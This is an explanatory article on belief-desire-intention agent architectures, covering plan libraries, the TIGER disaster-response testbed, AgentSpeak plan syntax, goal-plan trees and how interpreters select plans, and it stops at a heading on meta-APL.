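# Belief-desire-intention agents with parameterised plan libraries, and how they support bounded autonomy

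## What a belief-desire-intention agent is and how its autonomy is bounded

A belief-desire-intention (BDI) agent is a computer program that keeps explicit records of what it takes to be true, what it is trying to achieve and what it has committed to doing. It acts by selecting plans from a library its designers wrote in advance and filling in the plans' variables to suit the situation. The design draws on a theory of human planning the philosopher Michael Bratman developed in the 1980s. Engineers have since applied it to mobile robots, air-traffic management, fault diagnosis on the space shuttle, telecommunications networks and simulated air combat. These programs have to act without a person approving every step, so their designers must settle how much the programs may decide for themselves.

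### A truck with a survey task

One small example is TIGER, a testbed from the research institute SRI International. *Directing Agent Communities* (Myers and Morley, 2001) describes it as part of a disaster-response team working through a simulated hurricane in Central America. A separate agent controls each truck and helicopter. A coordinator agent assigns tasks, and a human supervisor directs the whole community of agents. Every task has a location, a type (such as survey or rescue), a priority from 0 to 10, a deadline and a status.

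Suppose the coordinator asks one truck to survey a town. The truck's beliefs include its own position and the state of the roads and bridges on the way. These beliefs may be wrong, for example if a bridge has collapsed overnight. Surveying the town becomes the truck's goal. An agent may have many desires that conflict with one another, and a goal is a desire that it has adopted. The truck has an intention once it picks a plan for the survey, replaces the plan's variable with this town, and starts to carry the plan out.

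Then a medical emergency occurs a few miles away. The truck can ignore it, postpone the survey and respond, or abandon the survey, and its library contains plans for all three. TIGER limits each truck to one active task, so the truck cannot do both at the same time.

### Why an agent needs intentions

A decision-theoretic agent has beliefs and desires, in the form of probabilities and payoffs, but no intentions. It works out which available action has the highest expected value and takes it. Rao and Georgeff (1995), in *BDI Agents*, argue that this approach fails when the world changes about as fast as the agent can calculate. In air-traffic control, for example, the wind may shift while the program is still computing a landing sequence, or while the aircraft are flying it. A program that recalculates after every change spends its time calculating, while an ordinary program that runs to completion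 regardless may end up pursuing something no longer worth doing or no longer possible. Rao and Georgeff propose that the agent store its chosen course of action as an intention and reconsider it only when something significant changes. This solution depends heavily on their assumption that the agent can recognise a potentially significant change instantly.

Bratman, Israel and Pollack (1988), in *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning*, start from the observation that a rational agent is committed to doing what she plans. Someone who has decided to attend a meeting works out how to get there, ignores options that would keep her away, and arranges other matters on the assumption that she will attend. She does not keep reconsidering how to spend the afternoon. Her intention gives her a definite problem to solve and reduces the number of options she has to compare.

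For this to work, intentions must be fairly stable, because an agent who reopens every decision gains nothing from having made it. They must also be partial, because an agent cannot foresee much of the future and detailed plans for it are often wasted effort. She may decide to buy a book without yet choosing a route to the shop or a card to pay with. As the time approaches, she must fill in the missing steps, at least as far as she believes the plan requires. Bratman later wrote in *Rational Planning Agency* that such partial plans also help people organise their lives over time and with one another.

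Some philosophers hold that an intention is just a complex of beliefs and desires. Cariani points out in *Intention Reconsideration in Artificial Agents* that even if they are right, engineers have enough reason to store intentions separately, because intentions do a different job in the program from desires that the agent has not acted on.

In 1988, Bratman and colleagues reserved the word "plan" for what an agent has adopted and called the contents of the library recipes. In BDI programming, "plan" now usually means the stored recipe, and an intention is a plan that the agent has adopted.

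### The filter and the override

Bratman and colleagues turned this theory into an outline for a machine, which later writers call IRMA (Intelligent Resource-bounded Machine Architecture). A means-end reasoner proposes ways to complete what the agent already intends, and an opportunity analyser proposes responses to changes in the surroundings. A compatibility filter then checks each of these options against the agent's existing intentions. The agent deliberates only over the options that pass, weighing them against each other, and drops the rest.

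A truck on its way to survey a town on the west coast would thus discard a routine request to be in the east at the same hour. This saves work only if the check takes much less computation than the deliberation it replaces. One proposal in the 1988 paper is to test only whether two activities overlap in space and time, which for an important class of cases a computer can do in polynomial time (the work grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size). Such a filter will make mistakes. It may be "leaky" and let through incompatible options, or "clogged" and block options that would have fitted.

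A filter alone would make the agent too rigid. The truck would drive past the medical emergency because stopping conflicts with the survey. A second mechanism, the filter override, therefore runs alongside the filter and holds a list of conditions under which the agent should consider an incompatible option. If the emergency meets one of these conditions, the truck reconsiders the survey, but it may still carry on with it after deliberating.

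Bratman and colleagues use Rosie, an imaginary robot that repairs computer equipment, to examine how sensitive the override should be. In one case, Rosie brings a new tube to replace the one in a faulty display, but finds that someone has merely turned the contrast down. She reconsiders and turns it up, so her caution saves an expensive part. In another, she finds that the old tube can be repaired, weighs repair against replacement at length, and chooses repair. Repair is only slightly better, so the improvement doesn't justify the time spent deliberating. In a third, she notices a spare tube of a different kind but uses her own without comparing them. This boldness is worthwhile if her tube is better or if the comparison would have kept her from more important work, but not if the spare is better and the comparison easy.

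No setting of the override avoids all the bad cases. Making Rosie less likely to waste time reconsidering makes her more likely to miss a worthwhile change, and vice versa. A perfect override would make deliberation pointless, because an agent that reopened a decision when, and only when, doing so would lead to a worthwhile change might as well adopt the new option at once.

The 1988 paper does not specify the override's conditions. Cariani finds later proposals either too specific to one task or too computationally demanding, and suggests that an agent reconsider whenever an incompatible option is valuable enough on some single dimension that takes almost no computation to check. TIGER has such a dimension, since it rates the severity of emergencies and the priority of tasks on the same integer scale from 0 to 10. A truck can compare the two numbers before considering anything else.

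Cariani quotes an observation by Pollack and Marc Ringuette that a separate filter may be redundant when deliberation is extremely simple. He accepts this for narrow tasks but rejects it for open-ended ones, such as deciding when to change the subject of a conversation. Much BDI work since then has dropped the override as a separate component and handled reconsideration in other ways.

### From theory to software

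The first BDI software was developed alongside the theory. Georgeff and Lansky (1987), in *Reactive Reasoning and Planning*, describe the Procedural Reasoning System (PRS), which they developed at SRI while taking part in a research group on rational agency with Bratman, Israel and Pollack. De Silva, Meneguzzi and Logan, in *An Operational Semantics for a Fragment of PRS*, call it arguably the first implementation of the BDI approach. PRS has a database of beliefs, a set of current goals, a library of procedures, and a stack of the procedures in progress, which serve as its intentions. An interpreter manages these components.

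Georgeff and Lansky tested PRS on Flakey, a mobile robot playing an astronaut's assistant on a space station. Flakey planned a path to a target room, left the room it was in, and navigated hallways and intersections, stopping when something blocked its path completely. When it detected a jet malfunction, simulated by a person at a keyboard, it interrupted this task and began a diagnosis based on actual space-shuttle procedures.

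A robot with stored procedures does not have to work out every plan from scratch. The planners of the time did so by searching through possible sequences of primitive actions, and the search could grow exponentially with the size of the problem. They also usually finished the whole plan before the robot moved. Georgeff and Lansky had two further objections. First, an agent learns much of what it needs to know only along the way. For example, a driver heading for the airport learns which lane to take by getting to the junction. Second, people seldom derive their procedures from first principles, having mostly learnt them or been told them. Stored procedures can also contain loops and conditionals that conventional planners did not handle. An agent that uses them can still search. Flakey ran a stored procedure for route planning to work out its routes from a map of rooms and corridors.

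Rao and Georgeff started from logic and met a similar difficulty. They had defined beliefs, desires and intentions precisely, as sets of possible worlds that branch into alternative futures, and had sketched an interpreter faithful to those definitions, but it relied on proofs that were not computable. Their practical version, based on PRS and its successor dMARS, gives up expressive power for speed. It stores only simple facts about the present, with no "either-or" or "if-then", treats plans as ready-made information about how to reach a goal, and keeps each intention as a stack of plans. They report that OASIS, an air-traffic system of this type that ran up to seventy or eighty agents at once, was under trial at Sydney airport with live radar data. In an air-combat simulator, replacing FORTRAN rules with plans cut the time needed to change tactics from two months to less than a day. That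 figure compares plans with only one older program, so it is better evidence that people can revise a plan library quickly than that the agents decide well.

In 1996, Rao condensed the PRS family into a small formal language, AgentSpeak(L), and Jason is a Java-based interpreter for an extended version of it. SRI built TIGER directly on PRS and later developed the SPARK framework. *The SPARK Agent Framework* (Morley and Myers, 2004) presents SPARK as an attempt to combine a clean formal semantics with the scale of real applications. SPARK includes techniques that let a user direct the agent, and it was used early on as the basis of a personal assistant for an office manager. The stored plan library has remained through all these changes of language. *Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents* (Agiollo and Omicini, 2025) counts dozens of new frameworks a year that add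 machine learning to BDI agents, but still describes plans in most BDI systems as fixed in advance.

### Two senses of "bounded"

Bratman and colleagues call an agent resource-bounded because it cannot carry out arbitrarily large computations in constant time. The filter, partial plans and stored procedures are all ways of coping with this limit. "Bounded autonomy", by contrast, refers to limits on what the agent has permission to do. For example, one of Myers and Morley's sample rules requires an agent to obtain permission before abandoning any survey task with a priority above 3. A truck under this rule must ask even if it has had ample time to conclude that it should abandon the survey.

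The plan library involves both kinds of limit. Designers stored plans to save the agent time, but this also fixed its range of actions. Any rules a supervisor adds apply within that range.

Myers and Morley define autonomy as the extent to which an agent may make decisions on its own initiative, and they say which decisions they mean. On each pass through its loop a BDI agent collects new goals and changes of belief, finds the plans that apply to them, and turns some of those plans into intentions. In the course of this it decides:

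1. whether to respond to a new goal or event;
2. which of several applicable plans to use;
3. what values to give the plan's variables.

For the truck, these decisions are whether to attend to the medical emergency, whether to find out about a town by driving there or by asking a relief organisation, and which site to use as a staging base. A supervisor can take back any of the three for selected tasks, and can change the arrangement during a mission. By default the agent decides alone, because Myers and Morley had in mind settings where agents need a high degree of autonomy. They also assume that the library covers everything the assigned tasks require, so the agent consults a person only for judgement and not to fill gaps in its know-how.

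They do not say so, but the definition implies that an agent's autonomy depends on the choices available to it as well as on its permission to choose. A truck with complete permission could still have almost nothing to decide if it had only one plan for each goal and one possible value for each variable. Judging how much autonomy a BDI agent has therefore requires looking at its plan library as well as its rules.

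### Autonomy as separation from outside influence

Huber, in *Considerations for Flexible Autonomy within BDI Intelligent Agent Architectures*, had proposed a quite different measure in 1999. He objected to earlier definitions on which an agent could have all its goals dictated from outside and still count as autonomous. He treats autonomy as insulation from outside influences, and measures it by counting the layers of reasoning and representation between them and the agent's internal records, separately for beliefs, goals, intentions and plans. At each layer of reasoning, the agent could examine what is coming in and refuse it. A score of zero means outsiders can write directly into the agent, and an infinite score means nothing outside can affect it.

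Huber applied the measure to his own BDI system, JAM. When an influence can travel by several paths, he uses the shortest, cautiously assuming that an agent is only as well insulated as its least protected path. In JAM's normal cycle, five layers separate the inputs from a new intention: generating a list of applicable plans, the list itself, selecting a plan, the selected plan, and adopting it. A path through plans that control other plans has only three layers, so intentions score 3. Beliefs, goals and the plan library each score 1, largely because the Observer, an optional procedure that JAM runs on every cycle, can alter them directly.

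Huber's measure is crude because a layer that checks incoming plans for dangerous actions counts the same as one that checks nothing important. He concedes that beyond some point extra layers would raise the score without any real benefit. His measure also rates the TIGER truck as less autonomous the more readily it takes on its supervisor's goals, which is what the supervisor wants it to do. Myers and Morley's definition suits a person who delegates work and needs to know which choices they have delegated with it.

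But Huber's measure covers a danger that the three decisions miss. He imagines a hostile outsider who slips a "virus" plan into an agent's library. The plan may sit unused, because it runs only if a matching goal or belief comes up. Once it runs, it has essentially complete control of the agent and could make it serve another. Until then, the agent would have decided whether to respond, which plan to use and what values to give its variables, all with its supervisor's full permission.

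## How a parameterised plan is written and what a library allows

How much a BDI agent can decide depends on how its designers wrote its plans. A plan is a template with three parts. The trigger is the new goal or change of belief that leads the agent to consider the plan. The context condition is what the agent must believe before starting it, and the body lists the steps. Variables in these parts stand for whatever differs between uses, such as the town, the vehicle or the task.

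### Three plans from TIGER

TIGER exists mainly to answer questions from the other teams in the disaster response, which handle supplies, repairs and medical care. They may ask about the state of the bridges in a region, or how much food and water a town needs. The coordinator agent places each request in a pool of tasks and keeps another pool of idle vehicles. It matches tasks to vehicles by comparing each task's properties with the vehicles' types and locations and with its information about the roads. A communications manager can also question simulated relief organisations and local officials, which may make sending a vehicle unnecessary. In an emergency, the coordinator bypasses the task pool and assigns one agent directly.

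In 2001, Myers and Morley gave TIGER's agents six actions for handling tasks and events, and wrote each as a separate plan. An agent can ignore an event, register it as a new task, or adopt a new task in response. It can also abandon its current task, postpone it, or transfer it back to the coordinator. Myers and Morley (2002), in *Resolving Conflicts in Agent Guidance*, simplify this to three plans for a vehicle that receives a new task:

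```
Immediate-Response
  trigger:            (task t)
  context condition:  (available)
  body:               {-(available), +(doing t)}; (do t)
  features: Adopt          role: NewTask = t

Delay-Response
  trigger:            (task t)
  context condition:  not (available)
  body:               +(pending t)
  features: Adopt, Delay   role: NewTask = t

Ignore-Response
  trigger:            (task t)
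  context condition:  true
  body:               +(ignored t)
  features: Ignore         role: NewTask = t
```

A plus sign adds a belief and a minus sign removes one. Braces enclose steps that run in parallel, and a semicolon separates steps that run in order.

Suppose the coordinator gives a truck the goal (task survey-12). The interpreter compares this goal with the trigger of every plan in the library. The goal matches the trigger (task t) if t is survey-12, so the interpreter gives t that value throughout the plan. All three plans are relevant. The interpreter then tests each plan's context condition against the truck's beliefs. If the truck believes that it is available, Immediate-Response and Ignore-Response are applicable. Otherwise, Delay-Response and Ignore-Response are applicable.

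Under Immediate-Response, the truck stops believing that it is available, records that it is doing survey-12, and takes on the subgoal (do survey-12). Other plans in the library carry out the survey and start a pending task when the active one ends.

A context condition can also supply values for variables. Another TIGER plan, Resolve-by-Delay, serves the goal of making the vehicle available. Its trigger contains no variable, but its context condition is (doing t0), and the interpreter finds a value for t0 by looking for a matching belief. If the truck is doing survey-12, t0 becomes survey-12 and the body pauses that task. If several beliefs matched, the agent would have several instances of the plan to choose between. A step in the body called a test goal can look up a value in the same way. *BDI Agent Architectures*, by de Silva, Meneguzzi and Logan, describes a test goal as a check on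 whether the agent believes some condition, which may also fill in variables.

De Silva and colleagues also point out that a programmer can replace an if-then-else statement in a plan body with two plans that have opposite context conditions. Immediate-Response and Delay-Response form such a pair. Writing them separately lets a supervisor's rules refer to each one, which would be harder if the choice were inside a single body. Ignore-Response has a condition that is always true, so a truck could ignore every task it received and still be acting within its library.

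A goal triggers each of these three plans. A change of belief can also trigger a plan, and a truck might have one for the new belief that an emergency has occurred nearby. When the trigger is a subgoal within an intention, the interpreter adds the chosen plan to that intention. A task from the coordinator or a change in the world comes from outside, so the interpreter starts a new intention with the plan it chooses.

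### The same plan in AgentSpeak

Rao's language AgentSpeak has a compact form for plans: a trigger, a colon, the context condition, an arrow and the body. In the syntax of its interpreter Jason, Immediate-Response becomes:

```
+!task(T) : available
    <- -available; +doing(T); !do(T).
```

`+!` marks a new goal. A plan triggered by a belief starts with `+` or `-` alone. The capital `T` is the variable, and `!do(T)` posts the subgoal of doing the task.

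The translation omits the braces because the steps of this body run one after another, so their order now matters. If the truck recorded the new task before dropping its belief that it was available, another task could arrive between the two steps, while the truck still held that belief.

Delay-Response's context condition could mean that the truck has no belief that it is available, or that it believes it is not available. In Jason, `not available` expresses the first and `~available` the second. Only `not available` works here, because Immediate-Response removes the belief that the truck is available without adding the contrary belief. With `~available`, Delay-Response would never become applicable and a busy truck could only ignore new tasks, unless another plan added the contrary belief.

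Léveillé (2025), in *Generating Plans for Belief-Desire-Intention (BDI) Agents Using Alternating-Time Temporal Logic (ATL)*, calls writing such plans by hand tedious and highly error-prone, and thinks it may not be feasible for complex behaviour in an environment with many possible states. He has a reason to stress the difficulty, since he is introducing a tool that writes plans automatically, but mistakes do occur even in tiny libraries. For example, Myers and Morley say elsewhere in their paper that Delay-Response needs an available vehicle, which is the opposite of the condition they wrote for it.

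### Features and roles

TIGER's plans have features and roles, which AgentSpeak's basic form lacks. These labels let a supervisor refer to plans without knowing their names or code. A feature is an attribute that distinguishes a plan from others for the same task. For example, two route-planning plans may have the same trigger and context condition, but one is Optimal and Slow while the other is Heuristic and Fast. A role gives a variable a meaningful name, so that location.1 in a route plan becomes the Start and location.2 the Destination.

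Features and roles together specify a class of plan instances. One of Myers and Morley's examples is every instance that has the feature Survey, lacks the feature Heuristic, and has its Start and Destination in the same sector. A rule about this class would also cover plans that designers add later, provided they label them correctly. The label does not affect what the plan's body does, so a mislabelled plan would run as usual, but the rules meant for it would not apply.

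Labels can also be broader than they sound. Delay-Response has the feature Adopt, because the truck has still decided to do the task eventually. A truck told to adopt medical emergencies can therefore still delay its response to them.

### Goal-plan trees and plan instances

Since a plan's body can contain subgoals, and each subgoal has plans of its own, a library has a branching structure. Logan, Thangarajah and Yorke-Smith (2017), in *Progressing Intention Progression*, describe it as a goal-plan tree. The root is a top-level goal. Below each goal are the alternative plans for it, of which the agent needs one, and below each plan are its steps, all of which the agent must carry out. A small tree for TIGER might look like this:

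```
goal: find out the state of a town
|-- plan: Ask
|     |-- contact an organisation
|     `-- record its report
`-- plan: Visit
      |-- goal: choose a route
      |     |-- plan: Optimal-Route
      |     `-- plan: Heuristic-Route
      |-- drive the route
      `-- inspect the town
```

The tree offers three ways to find out about a town: asking, visiting by the optimal route, and visiting by the heuristic one. At any given time, some branches are unavailable because their context conditions are not met. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (Winikoff, 2026) uses the example of an agent that wants coffee. It can go to the kitchen, which requires a staff card, to its colleague Ann's office if she is there, or to a shop if it has money. If Ann is out and the agent has no money, it must go to the kitchen, but it may still have a choice further down the tree between using its own card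 and borrowing one.

The tree shows templates, but there can be far more plan instances. Suppose the region has 50 towns and the agent can ask any of 8 organisations about each. Each town then has 8 ways of asking and 2 of visiting, so four templates yield 500 ways of finding out about one town or another. In general, a template with *k* variables that can each take *n* values has up to *n*<sup>*k*</sup> instances. A route plan whose start and destination must be different towns has 50 × 49 = 2,450 instances. If the context condition also requires both towns to be in the same sector, and there are five sectors of ten towns, 450 instances remain.

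This growth lets a small parameterised library cover many cases. When the agent learns of another town, it can survey that town without anyone writing a new plan. The agent's range of behaviour can therefore grow while the library stays the same.

### What the library bounds

An agent that acts only through its plans can take only the actions those plans contain. Yadav and Sardina (2012) formalise this idea in *Reasoning about Agent Programs using ATL-like Logics*. They write a plan as φ[α]ψ, meaning that α is a reasonable thing to do if the agent believes φ and wants to achieve ψ. A strategy is rational for a BDI agent only if every action in it comes from such a plan, at a moment when φ holds and ψ is still one of the agent's goals. Their logic can express whether a group of agents limited to rational strategies can bring about a result whatever everyone else does, and whether the group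 could do so if it were free to take any physically possible action. If the group can succeed only without the restriction, the agents lack the know-how or the goals for something they are physically able to do.

In their example, two players compete for a piece of gold. Three locations, A, B and C, lie in a row, with the gold at C and the depot at B. The agent starts at B and its opponent at A. The agent can win by moving to C, picking up the gold and returning to B to drop it. This requires plans for navigating, collecting and depositing. Without the collecting plans, the agent may lose, even though nothing physically prevents it from picking up the gold. Leaving plans out of a library to prevent harmful actions can therefore also stop an agent from doing its job.

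Yadav and Sardina assume that the agent stays within its plans, and they consider only plans with a single action and no variables. Their model therefore omits much of what makes a large library hard to predict. Whether a real program stays within its plans depends on its interpreter and on who can alter the library, as Huber's example of a hostile "virus" plan showed.

An agent that stays within its library may still produce results its designers did not foresee, because the library limits what the agent attempts, not what happens as a result. A truck may correctly follow its plan for driving to a town and still reach a collapsed bridge. In the gold game, the outcome depends on both players' moves. Logan and colleagues also cite the weather, imperfect perception and failed actions as sources of uncertainty.

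The values of the variables are also largely open. Immediate-Response accepts any task, so its effects depend on what the coordinator substitutes for t and on which plans exist for (do t). A designer can therefore check every template without checking every instance. In an extreme case, a library could consist of one plan whose body runs whatever command fills its variable, and this would limit almost nothing. A stricter context condition can rule out some values, but only those the designer thought to exclude.

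Plans that are sound separately can also cause problems when they run together. Myers and Morley mention plans that compete for a resource, that wait for each other indefinitely (deadlock), or whose outcome depends on which runs first (a race condition). They say such problems are generally difficult to detect in advance, and in 2002 they called them an open research area.

TIGER's three plans could produce a race condition if two tasks arrived together. The interpreter collects all new goals on each cycle before it executes any steps, so the truck would still believe it was available when the interpreter tested the context condition for each task. If the interpreter then adopted Immediate-Response for both, the truck would have two active tasks. The plans don't prevent this, so the coordinator or the interpreter would have to. Myers and Morley report that interactions between tasks were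 not an issue in TIGER, because the tasks are independent and each involves fewer than five subtasks. TIGER therefore provides little evidence about how larger libraries behave.

### Reactive plans without a goal

When a change of belief triggers a plan, the agent has no record of what the plan is for. In *Encapsulating Reactive Behaviour in Goal-based Plans for Programming BDI Agents*, Bordini, Hübner and colleagues (2020) regard this as a flaw in the standard plan model.

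Bordini and colleagues give an example from dMARS, where the event "thirsty" triggers the plan "makeTea". The plan's purpose, having a cup of tea, exists only in the designer's mind. The plan is also hard to reuse, because an agent might make tea for other reasons. They would make having tea the goal and treat thirst as one reason for adopting it. Similarly, a robot that returns to its charger when its battery runs low serves an unstated goal of keeping the charge above some level.

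The missing goal makes the agent's actions harder to explain. In Winikoff's method, the answer to "why did you do X?" comes partly from the goals above X in the goal-plan tree. If a truck left its survey because a new belief about an emergency triggered a plan, there would be no goal above that plan. The explanation could include the truck's belief about the emergency, but not what the truck was trying to achieve.

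Bordini and colleagues also object that a reaction needed for a particular goal has to be a separate plan, with nothing in the code connecting it to that goal. A truck may need to respond to a blocked road differently when it is evacuating people than when it is surveying a town. In a standard library, the designer has to remember which reactions belong to which goal.

Their remedy is to require every plan to have a goal as its trigger. Besides its context condition and body, a plan has a goal condition, which the agent uses to recognise when it has achieved the goal, and it may contain subplans and reactive rules. A change of belief triggers a reactive rule, but the rule can exist only inside a plan for a goal. When a belief changes, the interpreter searches each current intention for matching rules and places the steps of an applicable rule ahead of that intention's remaining steps. The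 interpreter also checks the goal conditions on every cycle and drops plans whose goals the agent has already achieved. These checks take some computation.

A survey plan could contain its own rule for blocked roads, which would have no effect once the survey was over. Under this model, designers would have to give each truck a standing goal, such as being ready to help, because a truck with no current intention would not react to an emergency. They would also have to account for duplicate rules, since a truck with the same emergency rule in two intentions would respond twice.

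Bordini and colleagues added their model to Jason and to ASTRA, another language based on AgentSpeak, and called the results Jason(ER) and ASTRA(ER). They tested both on the contract net protocol, in which an initiator announces a task, collects bids from participants and awards a contract. In the Jason(ER) version, the subgoal of collecting bids contains the rules for handling them and ends when everyone has answered or four seconds have passed. With one initiator and eleven participants, the running time grew linearly with the number of simultaneous protocols.

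Jason(ER) was also faster than ordinary Jason. The ordinary program spent time evaluating its plans for handling bids before it had finished announcing the task, and it needed an extra check to avoid awarding the same contract twice. Bordini and colleagues caution that the gain may be specific to this application. The two Jason programs also differ in structure, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the new plan model. ASTRA(ER) was also faster than ordinary ASTRA, and this is a better comparison because the two programs are almost identical apart from the nesting. The claim that nested plans make programming easier is based on code examples, not on tests with programmers.

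Designers can also use nesting to fix part of an agent's behaviour. In ASTRA(ER), a plan nested inside a goal takes precedence over plans elsewhere in the program, so code added later cannot override it. Bordini and colleagues demonstrate this with a reusable program for working through a queue. They leave the plan for handling each item outside the queue-processing goal so that other programs can supply their own. A second program nests its responses to "buy" and "pay" inside its own goal, so later extensions can add new kinds of item but cannot change those two responses. A designer could protect a truck's response to an emergency in the same way. But the general algorithm collects nested and outside plans in a single set and lets a user-defined function choose between them, so a nested plan is secure only if that function always selects it over outside plans.

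## How the agent selects a plan for a task or an event

The function that chooses between applicable plans is one step in a loop, the interpreter cycle, which a BDI agent repeats for as long as it runs. Languages differ in the details, but most follow something close to this:

```
repeat:
    update beliefs from sensors and messages
    add each change of belief and each new goal to events
    e          = select_event(events)
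    relevant   = plans whose trigger matches e
    applicable = instances of relevant plans whose
                 context condition the agent believes
    if applicable is not empty:
        p = select_plan(applicable)
        if e is a subgoal of an intention:
            put p on top of that intention
        else:
            start a new intention with p
    i = select_intention(intentions)
    execute a bounded number of steps of i
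```

The bound in the last line keeps the agent responsive. If the interpreter ran each plan to its end, a truck would not detect anything new until it finished its survey.

Bordini and colleagues describe how the interpreter turns sensor readings into events. It compares the current readings with the stored beliefs, adds a belief for each new fact, and removes each belief that the sensors no longer confirm. Each addition or removal creates an event. An unchanged fact creates none, so a truck reacts to an emergency once and not on every cycle while the emergency lasts. Taken literally, the rule would also erase whatever the truck had recorded for itself, such as (doing survey-12), because no sensor reports that. A working interpreter therefore has to distinguish beliefs that come from sensors from those the agent records itself, which Jason can do by labelling each belief with its source.

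### Three selection functions

AgentSpeak leaves three choices in this loop to functions that the programmer can replace. The first picks the event to handle in this cycle, the second picks one applicable plan instance, and the third picks the intention to advance.

Many programmers never replace the default methods for choosing plans and intentions. De Silva and colleagues report that many languages choose among applicable plans arbitrarily or in the order they appear in the program, and that changing this essentially means reimplementing part of the interpreter. According to teaching slides from the University of Liverpool, AgentSpeak chooses plans first in, first out by default. Jason's default for intentions is round robin, which executes one step of each intention in turn.

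These functions correspond only partly to the three decisions in Myers and Morley's definition of autonomy. The plan function makes two of those decisions together, because choosing an instance fixes both the plan and the values of the variables in its trigger and context condition. No function determines whether to respond. The agent responds whenever it has an applicable plan, so a designer who wants it to be able to decline must write a plan for declining, such as Ignore-Response. Myers and Morley do not list the choice of which intention to advance, because their interpreter executes some steps of every current intention on each cycle.

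Handling one event per cycle usually stops a truck from adopting two tasks that arrive together. In the first cycle, the truck adopts Immediate-Response for one task, and the plan's first step removes the belief that the truck is available, so the context condition fails for the other task in the second cycle. The truck may still adopt both tasks if it is also in the middle of sending a report, because round robin may give the report the next turn, leaving the truck still believing it is available when the second task comes up.

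### A truck receives a second task

Suppose a truck is carrying out survey-12, which has priority 4, when the coordinator sends it rescue-3, with priority 9. The truck believes (doing survey-12) and has no belief that it is available. The new goal (task rescue-3) becomes an event, and the interpreter tests the library against it:

| Plan | Does the trigger match? | Does the context condition hold? | Applicable? |
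|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate-Response | Yes, with t = rescue-3 | No: the truck does not believe (available) | No |
| Delay-Response | Yes, with t = rescue-3 | Yes: not (available) | Yes |
| Ignore-Response | Yes, with t = rescue-3 | Yes: always true | Yes |
| Resolve-by-Delay | No: it serves the goal of becoming available | Not tested | No |

Two plans remain. If the interpreter picks the first one in written order, it starts a new intention with Delay-Response. When that intention runs, its only step records (pending rescue-3), and the truck continues the survey.

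If the designer had put Ignore-Response at the top of the file, the truck would have discarded the rescue, as well as every task it received while idle. Changing only the plan's position in the file would therefore have made the truck useless.

Neither order depends on the priorities. A rescue of priority 9 waits behind a survey of priority 4 because no context condition refers to priority and none of the three response plans posts the goal of becoming available. The agents in Myers and Morley's 2001 system have more options, such as postponing the survey to start the rescue. An agent with more plans to choose from can do better, but choosing is harder.

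### Plans that no context condition can separate

Myers and Morley call plans operationally equivalent if they have the same trigger and context condition but embody different approaches. Optimal-Route and Heuristic-Route are an example. Any beliefs that make one applicable also make the other applicable, so the interpreter's tests cannot distinguish them, and the choice has to depend on something outside the context condition.

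Calling the plans equivalent may mislead, because they share only the conditions under which they may start. In an evacuation, for example, the difference between a slow route planner and a fast one matters a great deal.

The same problem arises with instances of a single plan. When a truck can ask any of eight organisations about a town, the interpreter has no basis for choosing the relief agency that answers promptly over the one that never answers. Delay-Response and Ignore-Response are not operationally equivalent, since only one of them applies to an idle truck, but when both pass their tests, the agent again has no basis for choosing between them.

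### Fixed order and numerical values

The simplest way to select a plan is to follow a fixed order. JACK and GOAL, two other BDI languages, also do this. Anyone who reads the program can see which plan comes first, and the choice takes almost no computation. However, the order is the same in every situation. It also applies only to templates, so it cannot rank two instances of the same template.

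Padgham and Singh (2013) observe in *Situational Preferences for BDI Plans* that programmers often work around this by narrowing the context conditions. In their example, an agent can travel between two cities by plane, train or bus, and the program lists flying first. The train is better for journeys under 500 km, so the programmer adds a requirement to the flight plan's context condition that the distance exceed 500 km. If the train is then full, the agent cannot fall back on flying, even though flights exist. The flight plan also now contains a fact about trains, and someone who later adds another means of transport may have to edit it again. In TIGER, the same mistake would be a Visit plan that forbids visiting any town with a working radio because asking is usually quicker. If nobody answered the radio, the truck could not go and look.

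Padgham and Singh propose to leave the context condition to state when a plan is possible, and to add a separate description of how good it is. Each plan has a default value and a list of conditions that carry values of their own. The interpreter works out a number for each applicable instance, using its current beliefs and the values of the instance's variables, and usually picks the highest. In the travel example:

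- flying has the value 5 by default, 2 if the airline's rating is below two stars, 7 if it is above four, and −10 if there is a warning of volcanic ash;
- the train has the value 3 by default and 8 if the distance is under 500 km.

For a journey of 300 km, the agent chooses the train, which scores 8, over the best airline, which scores 7, and can still fly if the train plan fails. A programmer can also set a minimum score below which the agent rejects every option, which makes sense where a failed attempt has serious consequences.

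When several conditions hold at once, the developer must specify how to combine their values, and the rule used can change which plan the agent selects. For example, on a 900 km journey with a five-star airline and an ash warning, the conditions give flying values of 7 and −10. If the agent uses the maximum, flying scores 7 against the train's 3, and the agent books a flight despite the ash warning. If it adds the values, flying scores −3 and the agent takes the train. Padgham and Singh mention both rules as intuitively reasonable and leave the decision to the developer.

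The scheme also cannot state directly that a higher airline rating is always better, so the programmer has to divide the ratings into bands and give each band a value. Padgham and Singh want each plan's values to be written in the plan itself, so that a reader can understand them without looking elsewhere. But a value of 7 is meaningful only in comparison with the values in competing plans, so anyone who adds a plan still has to know what scale the others use.

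Mohajeri Parizi, Sileno and van Engers compile preferences into the agent's plans before it runs. The programmer specifies which states of affairs are preferable, and a compiler combines this with the plans and knowledge of what the primitive actions do to produce prioritised plans that an ordinary interpreter such as Jason can execute. A supervisor can also supply preferences during a mission, as policies that rank the applicable plans.

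### Plans that choose plans

The Procedural Reasoning System allowed a more general method from the start. A metalevel plan, or metaplan, is a plan about the agent's other plans. It can read the set of applicable plans, evaluate them in any way the programming language permits, and select one. A metaplan for the busy truck could compare the priorities of rescue-3 (9) and survey-12 (4) and postpone the survey because its priority is lower.

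Interpreters bring metaplans into the cycle in different ways. De Silva and colleagues describe how OpenPRS, a later version of PRS, gives them higher priority than ordinary plans. When JACK finds more than one applicable plan, it creates a special goal, which a metaplan handles. The metaplan might choose the plan that has succeeded most often.

Metaplans can express any numerical scheme and much else, but Padgham and Singh object that this power makes them opaque. In the simulations they were working on, the people being simulated watch the agents, stop the program, and say things like "in this situation people would actually use plan X". If the reason for a choice is embedded in a procedure, the program cannot show it to them, and they cannot correct it without a programmer. A list of conditions and values is much easier to display and edit. It would also help a supervisor who wants to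 know why a truck left a survey, which is a reason to prefer a list wherever it can express the choice.

An agent with metaplans still needs a default. If several metaplans apply at once, the interpreter must eventually use a built-in rule to choose among them.

### Programming the cycle in meta-APL

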